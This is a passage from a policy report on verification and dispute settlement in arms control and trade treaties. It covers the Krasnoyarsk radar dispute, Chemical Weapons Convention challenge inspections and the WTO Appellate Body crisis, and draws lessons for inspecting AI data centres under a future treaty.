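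One of the most delicate cases, in Graybeal's view, involved the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" so that a country could not build a missile defence by calling it air defence. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the radar was tracking long-range missiles in flight, which could have been a first step towards upgrading the system or a way to take measurements during missile tests. The Soviet side denied any forbidden testing and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for measurement. The United States had said much the same in a 1972 statement, which Graybeal thought might have hurt the American case. The tracking stopped soon after Washington raised the issue. The talks never established the purpose of the tracking, but the two governments later agreed on a statement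 regulating such tests, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

Consultation was less useful where the negotiators had failed to agree on a rule. During SALT I the United States wanted to define a "heavy" missile by its volume, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States then announced its own nonbinding definition. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced, the United States complained in the commission but accepted that the missile did not violate the agreement. The commissioners soon left the matter to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on limits by weight.

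### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

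*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described the commission's exchange from a leaked secret US report. General Richard Ellis, the US commissioner, called the radar a violation and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it until the two sides had resolved the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused, called the charge "groundless" and said that the radar would track objects in space. Ellis replied that the radar's location and angle would prevent it from following the launch or landing of Soviet crewed spacecraft. It also resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

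Washington took the dispute public. In 1984 it called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the "almost".

Soviet officials privately agreed. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty and that the Americans had heard and disputed numerous explanations about space. The National Security Archive has translated the note.

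Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, used Katayev's papers to trace what happened next. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. In October Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, insisted on dismantling the radar. A month later the five senior officials in charge of Soviet arms policy advised holding out for American concessions in return for action on the radar. *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), a Soviet paper from the same files, responds to the American charge by pointing to a new US radar in Greenland.

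A review of the treaty in August 1988 ended without a settlement, and the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. In private, Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed ways to make losing the radar easier for the Soviets to accept. One was to dismantle it and perhaps put a space facility on the site, according to the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*.

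In September 1989 Shevardnadze conceded to Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). That autumn he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this last claim dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the officials' memo two years earlier.

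The violation was deliberate, but probably less sinister than many Americans had feared. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* had described the radar as a possible "battle manager" for missile defences across much of Soviet Asia. By June 1986, Hoffman writes, a secret CIA analysis had correctly identified the radar's purpose and the reason for its location, but the agency declassified none of it until 2000.

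### Cheap settlement or useful delay

Supporters of the commission thought privacy let governments clear up honest misunderstandings with little harm. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the two sides could discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that someone had cheated. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same accusation in public.

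The cases of the 1970s support this. The United States shrank its shelters while insisting that they were legal, and the Soviet Union took down its net and stopped tracking missiles with the SA-5 radar without admitting fault. A government can make such corrections more easily if nobody will treat them as a confession. At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, an ambassador told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*) that the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Russians were determined not to give.

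Critics thought the talks gave a cheat time. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the Soviet Union had deliberately left terms in SALT I undefined to protect weapons it was developing. The SS-19 fits that account fairly well. The SA-5 might too, since the radar could have stopped tracking missiles because its operators had all the data they wanted. Krasnoyarsk is much stronger evidence for the critics, because the Soviet Union gave a false explanation of the radar in 1983 and was still building it four years later.

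The private talks may not have caused the delay. Ellis had rejected the Soviet explanation during the talks, and publicity from 1984 onwards didn't produce a quick admission either. The United States had no further recourse, such as a right to inspect the site or a body that could rule on the dispute. It eventually prevailed by holding up agreements that Gorbachev wanted.

*Arms Control Discourse* puts some of the blame on Washington, arguing that the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, while accusations in the press made useful talks harder. This argument has some merit, but the commission could still reach agreement. In June 1985, during the radar dispute, it produced two "common understandings" on carrying out older agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. And Starodubov had given Ellis the false explanation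 before the public accusations began.

How hard a disputed practice was to correct probably explains the commission's record better than privacy does. A net could be taken down in an afternoon, but at the Krasnoyarsk radar station, which Shevardnadze compared to the Egyptian pyramids, the United States wanted the buildings demolished and their foundations blown up, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. Buchheim wrote that none of the Soviet practices the United States had questioned in the 1970s affected the strategic balance. The commission's good record in those years therefore comes from disputes in which neither side had much to lose by giving way.

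Privacy also caused problems in the United States. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public heard specific accusations of cheating but only general assurances in reply, and would tend to believe the accusations. Congressional committees received the understandings the commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings where American officials decided what to raise. Senator John Glenn feared that a president who had worked hard to sell a treaty would be slow to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered question would fester and undermine the treaty. Outsiders cannot easily test either view, which was part of Glenn's point.

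### The successor commissions

The commission outlived the Soviet Union. In 1997 the American and Russian commissioners took part in signing agreements that would have brought Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine into the ABM Treaty, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

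Later treaties copied the idea. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiation of the 2010 New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, told Dumbacher for *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that all US nuclear arms control treaties had included such a body. New START's was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which also had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise.

It last met in October 2021, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia called off a November 2022 session in Cairo the day before it was due to begin, describing this as a postponement. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. The United States proposed an emergency session in March, and Russia promptly refused.

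The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. The United States no longer had inspections, data or talks, so it could not tell whether Russia had exceeded the limit. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limit but declined to discuss American concerns. The United States said Russia's refusal to meet violated the treaty, and it withheld its own data in response to Russia's wider breaches, but it could not make the commission meet. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Dumbacher recommends a similar standing body in any new agreement.

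### Ambiguous silos and ambiguous workloads

An unexplained workload in a data centre poses much the same problem as an unfamiliar silo. Outsiders can see that it exists and could be forbidden, but not what it is for. Asking gives them a specific claim to test. If a government says that 8.6 million missing chip-hours were used for weather forecasting, verifiers can ask to re-run part of the forecast, which is a much narrower task than working out from scratch what 10,000 chips were doing. Even a lie can help, as when Starodubov said that the radar was for tracking spacecraft and Ellis could then check that claim against the radar's position and angle.

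The commission's practice of turning disputes into procedures would also carry over. Parties to an AI agreement could settle how operators report maintenance shutdowns, or what evidence a government must offer when the work is classified. A later breach would then be easier to recognise, as it was when the Soviet Union missed the four-month deadline. But Graybeal warned that an exact limit invites the other side to design around it. If the rules excused any site with fewer than five million unexplained chip-hours, a party that wanted to cheat would aim for 4.9 million at each of several sites.

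The commission's pace is much less suited to AI treaties. It first took up compliance questions in early 1975, almost two years after it opened, and the question of the launch-control silos remained open until 1977. Its sessions were about six months apart, so a ninety-day training run could begin and end between two of them. An extra session would help only if the suspected government attended and answered promptly, and neither the 1972 memorandum nor the commission's regulations set a deadline for a reply. Some draft AI agreements and the chemical weapons treaty do set one. Delay would also do more harm with AI, because a finished model can be copied in the meantime, while a missile silo stays where it is and the Soviet Union could still tear down its radar in the end.

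The other large difference is that a large training run under suspicion may belong to a private company. Governments owned the silos and radars, so they could look up the answer and order a change. A company's government might not know what the company was doing, might need new legal powers to find out, and could unknowingly pass on a false explanation. Confidential talks would have to protect trade secrets as well as military secrets, possibly from officials from countries with competing companies.

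Settlement could also be easier when the suspect is a private company. A government could stop the run and blame the company, without making the kind of admission that Moscow resisted for six years. But a government that had secretly ordered the run could use the same excuse. A treaty could rule that out by making each state responsible for all computing on its territory, though governments would then have more reason to defend their companies than to investigate them.

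## Inspecting a suspected site at short notice

When American officials doubted the Soviet account of the Krasnoyarsk radar, they had no right to send inspectors there. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the suspected state may not refuse. As of early December 2026, no member is publicly known to have requested one.

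The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the inspectors. Its members govern it through a conference, where each has one vote, and an Executive Council of 41 states.

### From a question to a report

A state that doubts another's compliance should normally begin by asking it for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the suspected state has ten days to send enough information to answer the question and explain how that information resolves the matter. The asking state can send its question directly or through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. If the reply is inadequate, the council can have experts examine the available data. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the asking state can request a special session of the full conference.

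China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust these consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the convention's wording supports its reading. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) explains that the drafters changed "shall make every effort" to consult into "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". An AI treaty would need to be at least as clear, because a government that could insist on 60 days of questions before an inspection could finish most of a 90-day training run in that time.

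The request for an inspection goes to the council and the OPCW's director-general at the same time. It must identify the site and the suspected violation and include the information behind the suspicion. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and preparations continue while it deliberates. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex of detailed rules, sets the time limits for the later steps.

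| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Suspected state learns which site it is | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| It starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
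| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

If everyone uses all the time available and the state gets only the minimum notice, the process takes about 39 days from notice to final report.

Much of the delay before entry comes from arguments over the perimeter, the boundary of the area to be inspected. Greengarden expected Syria, for example, to answer a request by proposing a much narrower perimeter. The annex rules this out because any alternative perimeter must contain the whole requested area. An obstructive state can only propose a larger area, which might still help it hide the important building among many harmless ones.

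A state with the minimum notice therefore has up to five days before inspectors enter, and for the first of those days it doesn't have to record what leaves. Inspectors also have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site. These gaps would matter more for a data centre than for a chemical weapons factory, where heavy equipment is hard to move and residues can persist. A data centre's operator could stop a forbidden training run within minutes, switch the chips to permitted work and have someone carry the model out on a storage drive.

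The timetable is faster for sites that a state has already declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving, and for most declared sites the briefing before they enter can last no more than three hours. An AI treaty with a register of data centres could set similarly short deadlines for inspecting them.

### Protecting secrets during the visit

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see, a process called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, or have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

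Inspectors may gather only information that bears on the suspicion, and they may not keep anything else. No national of the accusing or the accused state can join the team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the host can refuse the observer, and the final report must record the refusal.

Some of this would fail in a data centre, where the computers are what the inspectors are there to examine. A chemist can take a wipe sample from a pipe with every screen in the building switched off, but under the same conditions an inspector in a data centre can count chips and measure power but learn little about what the chips have been computing. To make up for this, the host would have to offer something else, such as re-running part of the declared work.

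Sampling would carry over better. Suppose a data centre has 1,250 servers and a forbidden run uses 40% of them. If inspectors pick ten servers at random, the chance that they include at least one from the run is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99%, and the operator exposes less than 1% of its servers. If the run uses only 5% of the servers, the inspectors need to examine 59 for a 95% chance of finding one. But a server is useful to them only if it still holds evidence of its earlier work. After several days' warning, that evidence would probably have to be in a log that the operator cannot alter, and such logs aren't ready yet.

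The inspectors report facts and assess how well the host cooperated, and the Executive Council decides what to do next. The council considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request fell within the treaty, and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If the state did abuse that right, the council can consider making it pay part of the cost.

### Voting to stop an inspection, or to start one

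The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 of the 41 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members do not vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats on the council, their missing votes count towards the eleven, so the inspection goes ahead if nine other members do not vote to stop it.

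The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty puts the burden on supporters of an inspection. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need yes votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. Twenty-two members could prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

The difference is largest when many states would rather not take sides. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted on whether to penalise Syria for using chemical weapons. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis of the vote, counts 87 in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. If a 51-member council had split in the same proportions, about 33 members would have voted yes, only three more than the test-ban treaty requires. On a council of 41, where stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, the members voting no would have held four or five seats. The comparison is rough, because council members do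 not mirror the whole membership. But the OPCW's members voted after years of investigation, and a council deciding whether to start an inspection would have much less evidence.

Requiring a vote to start an inspection better protects states against requests that a rival makes out of malice or curiosity, and a government with many secrets might refuse to join a treaty without that protection. But the chemical weapons treaty has a voting rule that strongly favours inspection, and no state has ever requested one. The main obstacle must come earlier, when a government decides whether to ask.

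### Why governments have not asked

The duty to show evidence is one deterrent to requesting an inspection. In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of them, but it never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons expert whom Greengarden cites, suggested that Washington did not want to reveal the intelligence behind the charge. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the treaty at the Guantánamo Bay naval base, also without requesting an inspection. An accused state can exploit this reluctance. When the council discussed American allegations against Sudan, the Sudanese delegation replied that objective handling "requires access to the information on which they were based", according to the Sudan Tribune. The request is fair, but granting it could also show Sudan what American intelligence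 is able to detect.

Governments may also fear retaliation, since the accused state can request an inspection of the accuser. Greengarden suggests that several countries make the request together, so that none stands out, and expects the council to reject a baseless request in return. The second part of this answer is weak because Greengarden also argues that the council would not stop an inspection of Syria, since only eleven members need to let it through. The same rule would protect a request from Syria and its friends.

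An inspection that finds nothing can also help a guilty state, which will present the result as proof of innocence. Greengarden points out that the treaty doesn't limit repeat requests. But a second request would be harder to defend if the first inspection found nothing, and it would give the suspected state more chances to accuse the requesting state of abuse.

A suspected state's allies may also deter a government from requesting an inspection. They cannot easily stop the inspection itself, but they can make its consequences uncertain. Russia and China repeatedly vetoed action against Syria in the UN Security Council, so a government might reasonably have wondered what a damning inspection report would achieve.

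It is difficult to say which of these reasons matters most, because no suspicion has yet led to a request, and so there are no contrasting cases to compare. Long disuse may now be a reason in itself. Tucker warned that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more politically charged a first request becomes.

A book review from NDU Press (2018) says that two scholars, Busch and Pilat, criticise the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency for leaving such tools unused. The reviewer objects that using them may go further than the member states want. The reviewer is right about challenge inspections, because only a member state can request one.

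### Syria in 2018

Syria's use of chemical weapons produced the most serious argument for a first request. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a residential building in the rebel-held town of Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one site, the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

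The OPCW was already inspecting Barzah under a November 2016 Executive Council order that required two inspections a year. The first was due on 29 January 2017, with ten days' notice, but Syria postponed it on security grounds. The team did not get in until 25 February, and it did not inspect every area. On a later visit, in November 2017, inspectors found no listed chemicals in the samples and nothing that conflicted with the treaty.

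Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, asked why a government with intelligence good enough to choose targets had not used it to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden argues that the United States should have done so. Syria would have had hours of notice instead of weeks and would have had to record vehicles leaving the site. The accusers could also have sent an observer to check that the inspectors were thorough.

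This argument is persuasive about the value of speed, but less persuasive about what the inspectors would have found. Chlorine has many lawful uses, so finding it at a research centre would prove little unless something connected it to an attack. Syria might also have refused entry, as Greengarden concedes. A refusal would have given the accusers useful evidence, but it would also have damaged the procedure on its first use. Bombing Barzah avoided that risk but destroyed any chance of establishing what was there. Scientists who worked there said afterwards that the centre had produced medicines.

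### What states used instead

States have found several other ways to pursue a suspicion, the mildest of which is to request clarification. The state questioned must reply within ten days, though its answer may not be satisfactory. In October 2021, a group of 45 states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent the year before. Russia replied within days but also sent questions to some of its accusers, and the exchange did not settle the matter.

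For Syria, the OPCW set up a new fact-finding mission in 2014 that could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint team with the United Nations, created in August 2015, could name the perpetrators and first did so a year later. It usually blamed Syrian government forces, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to create an attribution team inside the organisation, where no state has a veto.

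That route eventually led to a penalty. In April 2020 the new team reported that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to disclose the facilities involved and any weapons it still held, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. They had never used the treaty's provision for sanctions before.

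The investigative teams spared governments much of the risk of accusing Syria. No single state had to sponsor each inquiry or supply all the evidence, and the members could vote on a report by professional investigators. A similar body might suit an AI treaty, but it would have to work much faster. The fact-finding mission also needed Syria's cooperation to reach the evidence. Chlorine disperses quickly, but after the Douma attack the mission's team was in the country for almost a week before it could enter the town.

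Sudan is now the main test of these alternatives. In April 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, and it imposed sanctions without waiting for an OPCW finding. Chad, Benin and Mauritania sought clarification through the OPCW in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. In September 2026 the OPCW told The National (2026) that the process was still under way. By then The Washington Post had published evidence of a secret programme to make chlorine bombs, and former investigators were calling for an international inquiry.

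The United States has pressed Sudan for access without calling for a challenge inspection, the procedure that would require it. In March 2026, the American delegation asked Sudan to declare its weapons and production sites and threatened to reconsider Sudan's seat on the Executive Council (*Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, 2026). The UK government urged Sudan to publish the results of its own investigation.

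Sudan's national committee told the council in July that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons use in the places it examined. The American ambassador rejected this as a substitute for independent verification and demanded "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Sudan's foreign ministry replied that it had invited American experts to investigate on the ground and had heard nothing back.

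In late November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help and that the council was still considering the case, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026). The next day the conference approved a list of African council members that leaves Sudan out from May 2027 (Matiashe, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*, 2026). This puts some diplomatic pressure on Sudan but doesn't help inspectors reach a suspected factory.

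Ukraine's supporters and Russia have also not requested a challenge inspection. Britain accuses Russia of habitually using banned chemicals and supports OPCW technical help for Ukraine's own investigations. Russia accuses Ukraine in turn and hopes that OPCW experts will visit in 2027, according to Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*.

Even a government willing to accuse another might now have to wait for an inspection. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States has not paid in full, and that Dallafior planned to pause operational activities in December. If an AI inspectorate relied on the United States and China for most of its money, either country could weaken it by withholding payment, without a vote.

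### Letting a computing anomaly trigger the visit

If governments will not accuse each other, a treaty could work without requiring an accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed this in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, after a two-day research event at Uppsala University in Sweden. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dated 1959 to 2015.

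Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases under treaties between two states, while an international institution supplies the inspectors in about 47% of cases under treaties with more members. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring of computing as the first layer and site visits as the second.

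They would also let certain computing anomalies trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron, so verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". Their published figures describe inspectors and monitoring and do not measure that pattern. The history of the chemical weapons treaty is consistent with their explanation, but equally consistent with the other explanations for why challenge inspections go unused.

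The proposal has an advantage whichever explanation is right. Because there is no accuser, the suspect has nobody to retaliate against, and nobody in particular is embarrassed if the inspection finds nothing. The evidence comes from the treaty's own sensors, so no government has to expose its spies or satellites.

Inspecting every alarm may be manageable, even if almost all are false. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, about 75 alarms a year, inspections on the chemical weapons timetable would take up to 8.5 days each, or about 640 days in total. That would require fewer than two teams in the field all year. For comparison, the OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in its first twenty years, or more than 300 a year. If the software raised 7,300 false alarms a year, however, the inspectorate would need about 170 teams. A first check by technical staff would make the trigger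 much more practical, leaving only about five visits a year in the first case and a few hundred in the second.

Frequent visits might even make inspection less offensive, because a government whose data centres are visited several times a year, like everyone else's, has little reason to treat the next visit as an accusation. This would work best if some visits were random, so that a team's arrival did not reveal that an alarm had gone off.

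Spying is a more serious objection. Almost every visit would take foreign inspectors into a data centre that had broken no rules, where they might learn about chip layouts, customers or research plans. The chemical weapons rules on managed access would limit what inspectors could record, but they would still remember what they saw. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million. A competing laboratory could therefore easily hire an inspector with the right skills.

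A rival could also provoke an inspection on purpose. If it learned which readings set off the trigger, it might tamper with a power meter or corrupt a shipping record to get a team into a site it wanted to see. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council can review whether the accusing state abused its right and can make it pay for the inspection. With an automatic trigger, there is no accuser to hold responsible, so the inspectorate would have to look for tampering itself, perhaps by checking whether alarms from one type of sensor kept leading to sites where nothing was wrong.

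Even with the trigger, a state can turn the inspectors away or spend days arguing about the perimeter, and its allies can oppose a penalty. Keeping inspectors permanently at the largest data centres could reduce the delay. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Resident inspectors at a data centre could examine an anomaly the same day, though the host would have to trust them with far more of its secrets.

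An automatic trigger is also useless at a site with no sensors, and a determined cheat would probably train its model in a hidden data centre. Syria's chemical weapons programme shows how hard it is to find what a government hides. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared, but Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). Syria resumed destroying munitions only after Assad fell in December 2024. By September 2026 its new government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). An AI treaty would need whistleblowers or national intelligence to find a hidden data centre while the government responsible is still in power, and probably a state willing to make the accusation.

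## Binding rulings and appeals: the World Trade Organization

Inspectors can report their findings, but somebody then has to rule on whether they show a violation of the treaty. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members, runs the busiest system for such rulings between governments. From 1995 to 2019, a state that lost a case could not block the ruling. The WTO's appeal court now has no judges, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing it.

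### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out the procedure. All members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which sets up panels to hear cases, adopts their reports and authorises retaliation. A government with a complaint must first ask for confidential consultations. The accused government has 10 days to reply and 30 to begin talks, and if it misses either deadline, the complainant can request a panel immediately. Otherwise, the complainant must normally wait 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases such as those about perishable goods.

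An accused government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to a panel on its extra duties on Brazilian goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it. China got a panel on Indian tariffs on its second request in June, a month after India blocked the first, as Kanth reported in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026).

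Panels usually have three members, and citizens of the countries in dispute can't serve unless both sides agree. If they can't agree on the members within 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's director-general to choose. The panel reads written arguments, holds hearings and shows both sides a draft so they can point out mistakes. It should finish within six months, and its report must reach WTO members within nine months of the panel's creation.

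The members must adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless all of them object or one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. They can reconsider the panel's legal reasoning but not its findings of fact, and must rule within 90 days. The members must then adopt the ruling within 30 days unless all of them object.

A losing government that can't comply at once gets a "reasonable period" to do so, usually no more than 15 months. If it still hasn't complied, the two sides can negotiate compensation, which normally means lower tariffs on other goods. If they fail to agree, the winner can ask to retaliate, for example by raising its tariffs on the loser's exports.

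The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators decide it, and the winner must wait for their decision before retaliating. The WTO rules do not allow a second arbitration. Because the arbitration is separate from the ruling, a dispute over the amount can delay the penalty for a couple of months but can't undo the ruling.

The procedure has a default for almost every point at which a government might refuse to cooperate.

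| Step | Time limit | If a government refuses or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | The complainant can request a panel |
| Creating a panel | Second meeting that considers the request | It goes ahead unless every member objects |
| Choosing its members | 20 days | The director-general chooses |
| Adopting a ruling | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal | It passes unless every member objects |
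| Setting a deadline to comply | 45 days to agree on one | An arbitrator sets it |
| Authorising retaliation | 30 days after that deadline, or longer with arbitration | It passes unless every member objects |
| Appointing appeal judges | "As they arise" | The seat stays empty |

The official timetable is still slow. Two months of consultations, a year from the panel's creation to the adoption of an appeal ruling, 15 months to comply and two months of arbitration add up to 31 months before retaliation begins.

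### The losing state's veto before 1995

The WTO took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, under which governments also brought disputes to panels. Members adopted panel reports by positive consensus, so a report passed only if nobody objected. In *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a study for the US Congress, Hart and Murrill (2021) explain that any country, including the one that had lost, could therefore block a panel or its report.

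In the negotiations that created the WTO, governments replaced the earlier consensus requirement with reverse consensus. A report is now adopted unless every member objects, so one member's support is enough, and the winner has no reason to object.

This kept states from judging their own cases, but it also meant they could no longer block a panel that read into an agreement something its signatories had never accepted. In 1988 the European Economic Community had conceded that letting a state judge its own case seemed illogical, but thought that stopping a state from blocking a legal interpretation it rejected was equally illogical. The negotiators removed the veto anyway and created the Appellate Body to correct panels' errors, but they did not create an equally easy way to correct the Appellate Body's own errors.

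### The record up to 2019

Governments used the new system heavily. By the end of 2019, they had brought about 590 disputes and panels had issued about 260 reports, according to Van den Bossche's *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?* (2023). Many disputes never reached a panel because they went no further than consultations. The Appellate Body issued 148 reports in all. By comparison, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states on any subject, gave 90 judgments between 1995 and September 2023.

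Van den Bossche, who sat on the Appellate Body from 2009 to 2019 and chaired it, calls the record of compliance excellent. There were notable exceptions. Howse points out in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the European side put up with retaliation for years rather than comply with rulings on bananas and hormone-treated beef. In November 2026 the United States was still presenting progress reports on a dispute over Japanese steel that the Appellate Body had decided in 2001.

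Retaliation was also much less useful to small countries. When the United States failed to comply with a ruling on internet gambling, Antigua won permission to suspend American intellectual property rights. Howse writes that Antigua never found a way to use that permission, given the difference in power between the two countries.

Cases often ran past their deadlines. In its last ten years the Appellate Body seldom met its 90-day limit, and in one Chinese case in 2011 it told the parties to expect a report after 153 days. Howse estimates that a dispute could take up to three years to go through the whole system. One reason was the number of appeals. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) cites figures that put the appeal rate at about 90% for a run of 105 panel reports.

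### How the appeal court lost its judges

Appellate Body judges can serve up to two four-year terms. The rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, but appointments still need positive consensus. Each government therefore kept a veto over the judges, even though the negotiators had removed its veto over rulings.

The United States used that power cautiously at first. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American judge. It opposed a Kenyan candidate in 2014. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his rulings. Members later filled the vacant seats. Donald Trump's first administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired.

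On 11 December 2019, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had only one judge left, and it needs three to hear a case. The last judge's term ended in November 2020. The Appellate Body decided only three of the thirteen appeals that were pending in December 2019.

Other governments have asked to restart appointments at nearly every regular meeting since. The United States blocked the proposal for the 98th time in June 2026 and for the 102nd time on 24 November. By then 132 members supported it.

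### The American objections

The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) dates the US government's complaints back more than 20 years, long before the blockade. The most important complaint is that the judges exceeded their mandate. The 1994 rules forbid rulings that "add to or diminish" what governments agreed to, and in November 2026 the United States told the other members it had identified 56 examples of this between 2000 and 2019.

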